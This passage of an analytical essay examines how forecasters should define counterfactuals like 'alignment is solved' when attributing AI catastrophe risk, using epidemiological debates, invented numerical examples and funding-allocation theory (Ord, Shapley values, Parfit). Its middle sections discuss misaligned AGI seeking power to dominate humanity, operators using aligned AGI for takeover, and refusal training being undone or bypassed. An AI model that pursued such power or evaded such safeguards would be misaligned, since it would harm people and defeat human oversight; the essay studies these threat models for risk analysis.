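In the 6% example, where a race is under way, half of the possible futures have a misaligned system and a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the other half have a 2% risk. Preventing misalignment lowers the total to 2% if nothing else changes. People who say "if alignment were solved" are seldom this exact. They may mean a published technique or a law requiring every developer to use it, and these would leave very different amounts of risk.

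### Obesity, water and versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar vagueness since 2008, when Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman objected to estimates of how many deaths obesity causes. A person's weight can be changed in many ways, and the risk at a given weight may depend on how the person reached it. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, illustrate the consequence with made-up figures. Instead of attributing 100,000 deaths a year to obesity, a researcher would have to say that exercise would prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, diet 50,000, both together 120,000 and liposuction none.

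The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Hernán and James Robins, gives the example of a man called Zeus who gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but has no fatal heart attack before 50 if he gains it by eating more and all else is the same. The answer to "What would happen if Zeus gained 20 kg?" therefore depends on how he gains it.

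Epidemiologists call such alternatives versions of a treatment. Even "starting breastfeeding" has several versions, as *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* points out, because some mothers continue for three months and others stop sooner. Versions do no harm if they all lead to the same outcome. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, warns that otherwise an estimated effect may be an unusual average:

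risk under the treatment = Σ (probability of each version) × (risk under that version)

The average can change even when the official treatment stays the same. *Causal Inference* describes two hypothetical trials of an operation with identical patients and instructions. The instructions don't specify who operates. In the first trial, experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the second, patients go to surgeons regardless of risk, and many more die. Similarly, an alignment technique that half of all developers adopt would prevent more harm if the adopters were the ones building the most dangerous systems.

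Hernán's 2016 paper "Does water kill?" uses the London cholera epidemic of 1854 to show how much detail a question may require. Lundberg's slides build up the question in stages. It starts as whether drinking water kills, and ends as whether people die from drinking a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September, without rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts, compared with drinking only from other pumps. Hernán recommends adding detail "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

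Researchers often publish the vaguer figure anyway. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases* estimates how much less disease Belgium would have if people lost weight. Giving a single figure requires assuming that every way of losing weight has the same effect, which the paper describes as unlikely.

### Replies from Pearl and other critics

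In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) replies that Hernán and Taubman confuse a cause with the means of changing it. For Pearl, do(obesity) refers to an imaginary, minimal change that sets a person's body fat to a certain level, leaves everything else alone and lets the body respond as usual. It doesn't refer to a diet or an exercise programme. Pearl compares this to tyre pressure. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, but we can still talk about how pressure affects the ride.

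Pearl also thinks that such effects are useful for policy. A government can ban cigarette advertising, but it can't simply stop people smoking. Even so, knowing whether smoking causes cancer helps to assess many policies, because if it didn't, neither cigarette taxes nor school campaigns against smoking would reduce cancer. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that policymakers usually want to know what would happen if a policy were really in place, including its side effects. Pearl answered that a causal model can predict side effects too, as long as it describes them.

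Vandenbroucke and colleagues accuse Hernán and Taubman of a double standard. "Exercise" is vague in the same way as "obesity", since running and boxing may affect health differently, as may sprinting 100 metres and sprinting 200. If we had to know which versions of a cause mattered before we could ask about it, we could never begin. Sometimes the versions hardly matter. For example, blood pressure drugs work in several ways, but lowering the pressure brings broadly the same benefits whichever drug a patient takes. Vandenbroucke and colleagues also argue that a cause need not be something people can change, since high cholesterol caused heart disease before anyone had a good way to lower it.

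*Causal Inference* concedes that complete precision is neither necessary nor possible. For example, nobody has to specify whether a runner goes round the park clockwise. Experts decide when a question is precise enough, and later research may prove them wrong. The intervention also doesn't have to be humanly feasible, since geneticists could sensibly ask what a gene variant does before anyone knew how to edit genes. VanderWeele and others made the same point about feasibility in a letter. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) answered in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.* that the notion of an intervention was unclear. Hernán still maintains that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" isn't a good scientific question.

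Both sides would therefore let a forecaster ask what would happen if alignment were solved, even though nobody knows how to solve it. But Pearl's defence works only for a definite state of affairs. He says that obesity should ideally be described by several bodily measurements, and that an instruction like "paint the wall red or blue" has a range of possible results without further assumptions. "Alignment is solved" is like the wall instruction because it doesn't specify what the solved state is or how people reach it.

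### What "solved" leaves open

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to define a solution to alignment in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*. His conditions include that people have avoided a bad form of AI takeover, have built the dangerous kind of superintelligent AI, and can get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from some of these systems.

These conditions don't require every system to be aligned. Carlsmith (2024), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, lists four ways to avoid a bad takeover. People could avoid depending on the systems' alignment, ensure that the systems don't try to take over, ensure that attempts fail, or ensure that the takeover is somehow acceptable. Under the third option, misaligned systems still exist and could do serious damage in trying to take over. In a revised essay with the same title, Carlsmith (2025) requires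 systems to be safe and useful, but they need not remain safe at every scale, stay under human control permanently or fully share human values.

A forecaster would still have to answer several questions:

- Whose wishes do the systems follow: the developer's, the user's, a government's or everyone's?
- When does the solution arrive?
- How much slower or more expensive does it make AI systems?
- How many developers use it?
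- What does it do to misuse and to the pace of deployment?

The answers can change the result considerably. If the danger in the 6% example is constant over the period and a perfect technique arrives halfway through, the risk falls to about 4% instead of 2%.

Partial adoption can achieve even less. Suppose four developers each have an independent 16% chance of deploying a misaligned system, so the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if any of them does, regardless of how many. If one developer adopts a perfect technique, the chance of a misaligned system falls only to 41% and the total risk to 5.3%. If three adopt it, the total risk falls to 3.3%. An expensive technique is likely to have few adopters during a race, so cost and adoption should be considered together.

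The forecaster also has to imagine that people solve alignment without inferring from this how hard the problem was. Actually learning that they had solved it would be evidence that it had been fairly easy.

### Four versions of the 6% example

The table below starts from the 6% risk and gives four meanings to "alignment is solved". As before, the numbers are invented.

| What changes | Calculation | Remaining risk | Reduction |
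|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment vanishes and nothing else changes | 100% × 2% | 2% | 67% |
| The chance of a misaligned system halves | 75% × 2% + 25% × 10% | 4% | 33% |
| Misalignment vanishes, but misuse doubles the remaining risk | 2 × 2% | 4% | 33% |
| Misalignment vanishes, and aligned systems halve the remaining risk | ½ × 2% | 1% | 83% |

Two forecasters could agree on every number in the original example and still disagree about whether solving alignment would remove a third of the risk or five sixths of it. Part of the disagreement would be about words. The 33% comes from halving the chance of a misaligned system, which is a partial reduction, so it is a potential impact fraction. The other three rows show the effect of removing misalignment completely. But those rows rest on different predictions about whether people would misuse aligned systems more and whether the systems would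 help prevent other disasters.

The remaining risk is 4% in both the second and third rows, but the ways to reduce it differ. In the second, more than half of the risk comes from futures with a misaligned system, so persuading more developers to use the technique would help. In the third, every system is aligned, so only measures against misuse and other dangers can lower the risk further.

The changes can also combine. If the chance of a misaligned system halves and misuse doubles the risk in futures with aligned systems, the total is 75% × 4% + 25% × 10% = 5.5%, a relative reduction of only 8%.

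Solving alignment would do no good only if the remaining risk tripled, from 2% to 6%. The break-even multiplier is the current risk divided by the risk without misalignment. A forecaster who attributes 90% of the risk to misalignment should therefore expect a solution to help unless it multiplies the other risks by at least ten. For a forecaster who attributes 50% to misalignment, the threshold is two.

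A forecaster who can't choose between versions can report the risk under each one, along with the average. If all four are equally likely, the expected risk is 2.75%, a reduction of 54%.

### Could alignment make misuse worse?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue for something like the third row. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. They also assume that it pursues goals. The argument has four main premises:

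1. AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. A misaligned AGI would probably try to do so, because power helps with almost any goal.
3. An aligned AGI does what its operators want, even if they want to dominate everyone else.
4. Operators could not carry out a complicated plan with an AGI that didn't follow their wishes.

If these are right, misalignment risks a takeover by AI, and alignment risks a takeover by whoever controls it.

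One objection to the second premise is that extreme power may be no more useful than moderate power for most goals, and seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that a system whose goals have no limit in time or space would always benefit from more power. Another objection is that an AGI might follow competing rules of thumb instead of maximising anything. They answer that it would probably still be able to plan, and that training favours rules of thumb that work, and seeking power could be one of them. They consider the premise credible but not established.

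The third premise depends on whose goals the system shares and whether it keeps up when those goals change. If an AGI is aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, nobody is left out for it to harm. A system with "static" alignment shares its operators' present goals but doesn't follow later changes, which makes it less useful for a long criminal plan and more likely to become misaligned. A system with "dynamic" alignment follows those changes, so it is easier to misuse. With luck, partial alignment would be enough to prevent a takeover without making misuse easy, but it could also make misuse easy without preventing a takeover. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on the methods developers use.

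Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss two current methods that they think create a trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal activity. Both methods give fine control to whoever applies them, including a developer who wants to turn a safe system to malicious ends. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this, and users regularly found ways round it when the paper was written in 2025.

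They admit that failing to prevent misuse isn't the same as making it more likely. But they argue that alignment training does make misuse more likely, because a system without any would be too unpredictable for anyone to use in a catastrophic plan. An AGI that firmly opposed misuse might resist it strongly, but customers may not want an assistant that refuses instructions. Some safety researchers also want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct the systems' goals. A system that accepts correction from its makers might also accept new goals from a thief.

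This argument supports the third row less directly than it seems to. Half of the futures in the 6% example already have aligned systems, and the 2% risk in those futures includes the risk of misuse. For that risk to double, solving alignment would have to make misuse worse than it already is with aligned systems. That could happen if the new technique gave malicious people finer control, or if confidence in it led companies to release more powerful systems to more people. Otherwise, raising the 2% would count the same misuse twice.

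Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't recommend abandoning alignment, which may be worth the added risk of misuse. They suggest more work on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when people try to subvert it, and on ways of controlling AI systems without giving anyone such fine control over their goals.

### Catastrophes "due to AI"

In the fourth row, aligned systems prevent disasters that misalignment did not cause. The same possibility complicates the 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers. The survey defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included catastrophes that AI caused directly, those that would not have happened without AI, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

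One reader pointed out that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war in a world without AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented it. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. They guessed that few respondents had thought of such cases, though at least one remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another reader objected to combining the risks of too much AI and too little, because the remedies are so different. The organisers answered that the survey was about what might go wrong, not remedies.

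The survey's definition is consistent but unusual. It compares the present world with any world in which people handle AI better. An attributable fraction for AI would normally compare the present world with one that has no advanced AI, and the war in the reader's example would still happen there. Under the survey's definition, the more disasters a well-run AI could prevent, the more of them are "due to AI", even if AI itself becomes no more dangerous.

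Suppose that AI brings about 40 of 100 existential catastrophes, 20 of them through misalignment. An aligned AI would have prevented another 30, and no change to AI would have prevented the last 30. Under the narrower definition, only the first 40 are due to AI, and misalignment accounts for 50% of them. The survey's definition adds the 30 that an aligned AI would have prevented, which reduces misalignment's share to 29% of 70. Those 30 would mostly belong under "other scenarios", because the survey's war scenario required AI to have made the war worse. Respondents could therefore have disagreed partly because they read the definition differently.

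### "No misuse" and "no racing"

"No misuse" is ambiguous in the same ways, first about whose misuse counts. Shah and colleagues count only harm the developer did not intend, which excludes a developer who uses its own system to seize power, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung include that case. In the hundred-futures example, removing misuse prevents 40 catastrophes. If the developer is responsible for 10 of those, removing misuse in the narrower sense prevents only 30.

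The effect also depends on how misuse is prevented. A government could limit powerful systems to a few trusted companies, train models to refuse dangerous requests, or catch more of the people who make such requests. Limiting access would keep the systems away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power in those companies, which could make them more likely to misuse the systems. It would also make safety research harder for independent scientists, who benefit from studying the models directly.

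For racing, a forecaster has to specify when and how the race ends and how much competition remains. In the 6% example, ending the race lowers the risk to 1.8% only if it ends early enough for developers to align their systems as carefully as they would have without a race. If it ends after they have trained the systems but before they release them, the chance of a misaligned system stays at 50%. The risk is then 50% × 1% + 50% × 5% = 3%, a reduction of 50% instead of 70%.

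Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think slowing the race may be a "uniform improvement", meaning it would reduce the risk from either misalignment or misuse without increasing the other. This seems plausible for an agreement that gives every developer more time. It's less clear for a race that ends because one company buys its rivals or a government takes over all of them. If the resulting monopoly added 1 percentage point of risk from abuse of power, an early end to the race would leave a risk of 2.8%, a reduction of 53%.

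### A template

A forecaster can avoid most of these ambiguities by filling in the blanks below:

> In [the world as it is now expected to develop], the probability of [the catastrophe, as defined] before [end date] is [x]. If [who] brings about [exactly what change] by [date], using [what method], in [which systems or countries], the probability becomes [y]. To estimate [y], we hold [these things] fixed and let [these other things] respond.

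For the third row of the table, the result might be:

> Suppose that every leading developer, before releasing its first AGI, adopts a technique that makes the system do what its operator wants at no extra cost. We hold the race and the rules on access fixed but let misuse change in response. The probability of an AI catastrophe before 2040 is then 4%, compared with 6% if the present race continues without the technique.

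## Using shares of risk to set priorities

An attributable fraction measures how much the risk would fall if a factor were removed completely, which no funder can buy. Funders can buy a partial reduction in a factor, or a small chance of a large one, and the price differs from factor to factor. An attributable fraction of 55% for misalignment therefore does not by itself justify spending 55% of a safety budget on it.

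Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on one of three programmes. Each has some chance, invented for this example, of removing its factor from all hundred futures, and otherwise achieves nothing.

| Programme | Chance of success | Catastrophes prevented by success | Expected number prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1% | 55 | 0.55 |
| Measures against misuse | 5% | 40 | 2 |
| A campaign to end the race | 0.5% | 55 | 0.28 |

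Misuse has the smallest attributable fraction, but spending on it prevents more than three times as many catastrophes as spending on alignment.

A share of the risk measures only importance, which is one of three quantities that charitable funders often multiply to compare problems. Importance is the value of solving the whole problem, tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources.

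### The principle of proportionality

Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* that an ideal portfolio of spending would fund each risk "in proportion to its contribution to total risk" if the risks are equally tractable or we have no idea which is more tractable (quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*). This rule concerns the whole world's spending, not one donor's.

Ord credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who offered it as a conjecture. In his essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems, where the benefit of solving each one is known but its difficulty is not. He suggests working on all of them at once and giving each resources in proportion to its benefit, but adds that he saw no easy way to analyse the question. Critics of Ord's chapter complain that the book gives no proof either.

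A proof is short if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to the chance of solving a problem. Let Vᵢ be the benefit of solving problem i, xᵢ the amount spent on it and k a constant that is the same for every problem. Then

expected benefit of one more dollar = k × Vᵢ / xᵢ

The best division of a fixed budget makes this figure the same for every problem, since otherwise moving a dollar from one problem to another would help. Spending on each problem must therefore be proportional to its Vᵢ.

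It is less certain that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt argues that they are roughly logarithmic if difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, difficulty is unrelated to benefit and no single problem is worth vastly more than the rest. He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the foundation Open Philanthropy has tended to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic, but in 2021 it modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a curve that flattens more slowly. On that curve, one more dollar adds benefit proportional to Vᵢ / xᵢ^0.375. The best amount to spend on each risk is then proportional to Vᵢ^2.67, so a risk twice as large should get more than six times as much money.

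The assumption that all risks are equally tractable is also doubtful. Critics of the rule point out that scientists understand engineered pandemics fairly well, so the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering and policy problems, whereas nobody knows how hard alignment is. Ord himself suggests in a note that the same effort might change the odds of any risk by the same factor. Halving the odds lowers a 50% risk by 17 percentage points but a 90% risk by only 8, so a forecaster who thinks catastrophe almost certain might expect the same effort to reduce the risk by less.

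When causes interact, "contribution to total risk" doesn't have a single meaning. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* describes a similar problem with asking which existential risk is biggest, a question that makes sense if the risks are nearly independent. In the hundred futures, a funder with $150 million could apply Ord's rule in at least three ways.

| Meaning of "contribution" | Misalignment | Misuse | Racing |
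|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable fraction | $55.0m | $40.0m | $55.0m |
| Shapley value | $59.2m | $47.4m | $43.4m |
| Partition without a racing category, mixed cases to misalignment | $102.6m | $47.4m | $0 |

The attributable fractions are the best weights if nobody is likely to remove any of the factors soon, because each fraction measures the value of a small chance of removing its factor. It doesn't matter that they add up to 150%, since the rule uses only their proportions. But if alignment research starts to succeed, the weight for racing should fall.

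A small donor shouldn't copy the ideal portfolio even if everyone agrees on it. Ord tells donors to ask where more resources would most reduce the total risk, and thinks individuals and small groups will probably do best by concentrating on one risk. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* advises donors to find the cause that other funders most neglect and give only to that. If the ideal portfolio gives $55 million to ending the race, which has received only $5 million, and alignment and misuse are already fully funded, the next million should all go to ending the race.

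Two dangers with equal shares of the risk can deserve different amounts of money now if one might come earlier. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, we should favour work on risks that might come early, partly because more people will probably work on the later ones.

### Choosing by Shapley value

Shapley values, which average a contribution over every order in which the contributors could be added, can divide credit among people as well as among causes. In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere also recommends using them to choose projects. He argues that people who each maximise their counterfactual impact, the difference they make given what everyone else does, can do worse together than people who maximise their Shapley values.

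In one of his examples, twenty people can work on a joint project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units, or each can do a separate project worth 10. If the other nineteen join, the last person's counterfactual impact is 100 from joining and 10 from working alone, so everyone joins and the total is 100. Each person's Shapley value is 5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so people who maximise it work separately and produce 200.

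Critics reply that the counterfactual calculation depends on a forecast, because joining is worth 100 only to someone who expects all the others to join. Anyone who expects even one person to stay out should work alone, and if the twenty can talk to each other, they can agree to work separately. One defender of Shapley values conceded that they are the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, but objected that telling people to forecast better doesn't show them how to cooperate. That objection seems fair, because twenty people who each correctly expect the others to join will stay in the worse project unless someone organises a change, though dividing the credit differently is only one way to do that.

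Dividing the credit can also lead people to the wrong choice. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejected the share-of-the-total view, which assigns each person an equal part of what a group achieves. He imagined a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. Four others will go whatever you do, and you could save ten people elsewhere by yourself. If you join the four, your share is a fifth of the hundred lives, or 20, so on this view you should join them. But the four would have saved all the miners without you, and the ten people you could have saved die.

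Parfit then supposed that only four people, including you, can reach the platform, and that you could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, so on this view you should save the fifty, even though the hundred miners would then die.

The Shapley values in these stories are also 20 and 25, so someone who used them to choose would make the same mistakes. The second story is a counterexample to an informal proof in Sempere's essay, which concludes that people who each maximise their Shapley value for the money they spend will together achieve the most good.

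Parfit considered repairing the view by subtracting what a person's joining takes from other people's shares and adding what it allows them to achieve. With both corrections, each of the four people needed on the platform is credited with the full hundred lives. But that figure is the difference the person's choice makes, and no longer a share of anything. A similar repair to Shapley values would have everyone maximise the sum of all the values, but that sum is the total benefit, so there would be no need to calculate the values first.

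### When nobody makes a difference

Sempere's case of the ten people who release the same harmful AI model is harder for the counterfactual measure. A single release would be enough to cause all the damage, which he puts at 10 million units. Each person's Shapley value is 1 million units, but their counterfactual impact is zero if the other nine are certain to act.

People deciding whether to release a model are seldom certain what nine others will do. The expected damage from one person's release is 10 million units multiplied by the chance that nobody else releases it. If each of the others independently has a 50% chance of releasing it, the expected damage is about 20,000 units. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 3.9 million, nearly four times the Shapley value. Improving the forecast of what the others will do therefore helps more with this decision than dividing the damage equally.

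But a forecast can't help if the other nine really are certain to act. Each person then correctly predicts that holding back would achieve nothing, so all ten act and the damage happens. Preventing it takes an actor that can affect all ten, such as a government that bans the release of the model. An effective ban would have a counterfactual impact of the full 10 million units, even though each person's impact is zero.

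In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He withdrew this claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), and argued that we need only consider the expected effects of single acts. If a person loses nothing by holding back, doing so can't make the outcome worse and may improve it if the others hold back too. Anyone who sees the slightest chance of that should therefore hold back. If there is no such chance, Parfit thought blame could still depend on why the person acted.

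### Ending the race in the hundred futures

Suppose a funder is considering a campaign to end the race. Other groups have a 20% chance of removing misalignment, and nobody will remove misuse. Ending the race prevents 55 catastrophes if misalignment remains, but only 20 if those groups remove it.

expected number prevented = 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 55 = 48

The attributable fraction of 55 is too high for this decision because it assumes that misalignment will remain. The Shapley value of 27.5 is much too low. It would be right for a funder who thought other groups were equally likely to remove neither misalignment nor misuse, just one of them, or both, and who had no idea which they would remove if they removed just one.

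Removing misuse would prevent 40 catastrophes whether or not misalignment remains. If the two campaigns cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, the funder should therefore choose the campaign against the race, unless other groups have more than a 43% chance of removing misalignment. A ranking by Shapley values would put misuse first (30 against 27.5) regardless of what those groups were expected to do.

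The figure of 48 applies only to a campaign that is certain to succeed. With the 0.5% chance of success in the earlier table, the $10 million campaign would prevent 0.24 catastrophes in expectation.

The calculation also assumes that ending the race doesn't affect the work on alignment. If developers with more time had a 40% chance of removing misalignment instead of 20%, the campaign would get credit for that too. Success would then prevent 52 catastrophes:

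- with the race ended: 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 75 = 63 prevented
- with the race still under way: 0.2 × 55 = 11 prevented

If alignment funders instead relaxed once the race was over, and the chance fell to zero, the figure would be 55 − 11 = 44.

Charities also have to account for how other funders respond to their spending. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that would otherwise have done half as much good. The Against Malaria Foundation's counterfactual impact is worth $1.2 million, because it includes the $200,000 in value gained by moving the Gates Foundation's money to a better use.

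Many people who work on AI risk have only a tiny chance of changing the outcome, but this is no reason to switch to shares. Parfit gives the example of a voter in a large, closely divided American state, who by one estimate had about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were about 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the average benefit each American would get if that candidate won. That tiny chance already reflects the number of voters, so dividing the benefit among them as well would discount it twice.

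### Benefits that come all at once

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, think that Shapley values could in principle help evaluate projects whose benefits come in large lumps. If moving a boulder takes two people, the first to push achieves nothing and the second seems to achieve everything, but Shapley values give them equal credit because both were needed.

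Calculating the values requires knowing what every possible group would achieve, which here means knowing that the boulder takes two people. Côté and Steuwer argue that such information is rarely available for social change. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once enough families had stopped, but nobody could have known beforehand how many would be enough. No other country had practised it, so there was no earlier case to learn from.

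An agreement to end an AI race may have a similar threshold, and counterfactual estimates depend on it as much as Shapley values do. Past results are a poor guide to the value of the next signature. Suppose five companies are racing, and the race ends once enough of them sign an agreement. If the required number is equally likely to be anything from one to five, the first signature has a one in five chance of ending the race and prevents 11 catastrophes in expectation. If two companies have signed without effect, the third signature has a one in three chance and prevents 18 in expectation. A funder who looked only at past results would conclude that signatures are worthless, even though the expected value of the next one has risen.

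As the example shows, a funder can still calculate with a rough guess about the threshold. Côté and Steuwer accept that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others.

### Purposes other than funding

Deciding what to fund is only one reason to measure a factor's contribution, and other purposes call for other measures.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Result for racing in the hundred futures |
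|---|---|---|
| Funding | Expected reduction in risk for the money, given what others will probably do | 48 catastrophes × the chance of success, compared with the cost |
| Explaining a catastrophe | Probability of necessity | 55%, before anyone knows which of the futures occurred |
| Assigning responsibility | Shares set by an agreed rule, such as Shapley values | 27.5 |
| Informing the public | A partition with a category for each combination of causes | 35 with misalignment and 20 with misuse |

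If two dangers were each enough to cause the catastrophe, investigators would also need evidence about which one struck first.

Responsibility for paying compensation does have to be divided, but agreeing on each party's share doesn't settle how much that party can be made to pay. *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* contrasts two systems. Under joint and several liability, each party responsible for a single injury can be made to pay for all of it and must then seek contributions from the others. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share. Suppose a developer and a security contractor are equally responsible for $90 million of damage and the contractor is bankrupt. The developer pays $90 million under joint and several liability but only $45 million under proportionate liability, which leaves the victims to bear the other $45 million.

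People who cause harm together do not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. In the 1988 draft, Parfit argues that someone who attempts murder and fails by luck is as guilty as someone who succeeds. On that view, how much blame a reckless developer deserves depends on what its managers intended and had reason to expect, and cannot be calculated from its share of the harm.

The main danger in reporting shares of risk to the public is that readers will add up overlapping figures. A sentence such as "In 35 of 100 catastrophes, stopping either the race or the misalignment would have been enough" counts each catastrophe once and still shows that there were two ways to prevent it.

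Organisations that publish their own counterfactual impact can mislead people in the same way. Sempere imagines a charity, the evaluator that recommends it, a philosopher who makes it popular and a donor, all of whom are needed to save one life. If each spends $5,000, each can truthfully say they saved a life for $5,000. But a foundation that wanted to save another life by paying for all four steps would need $20,000.
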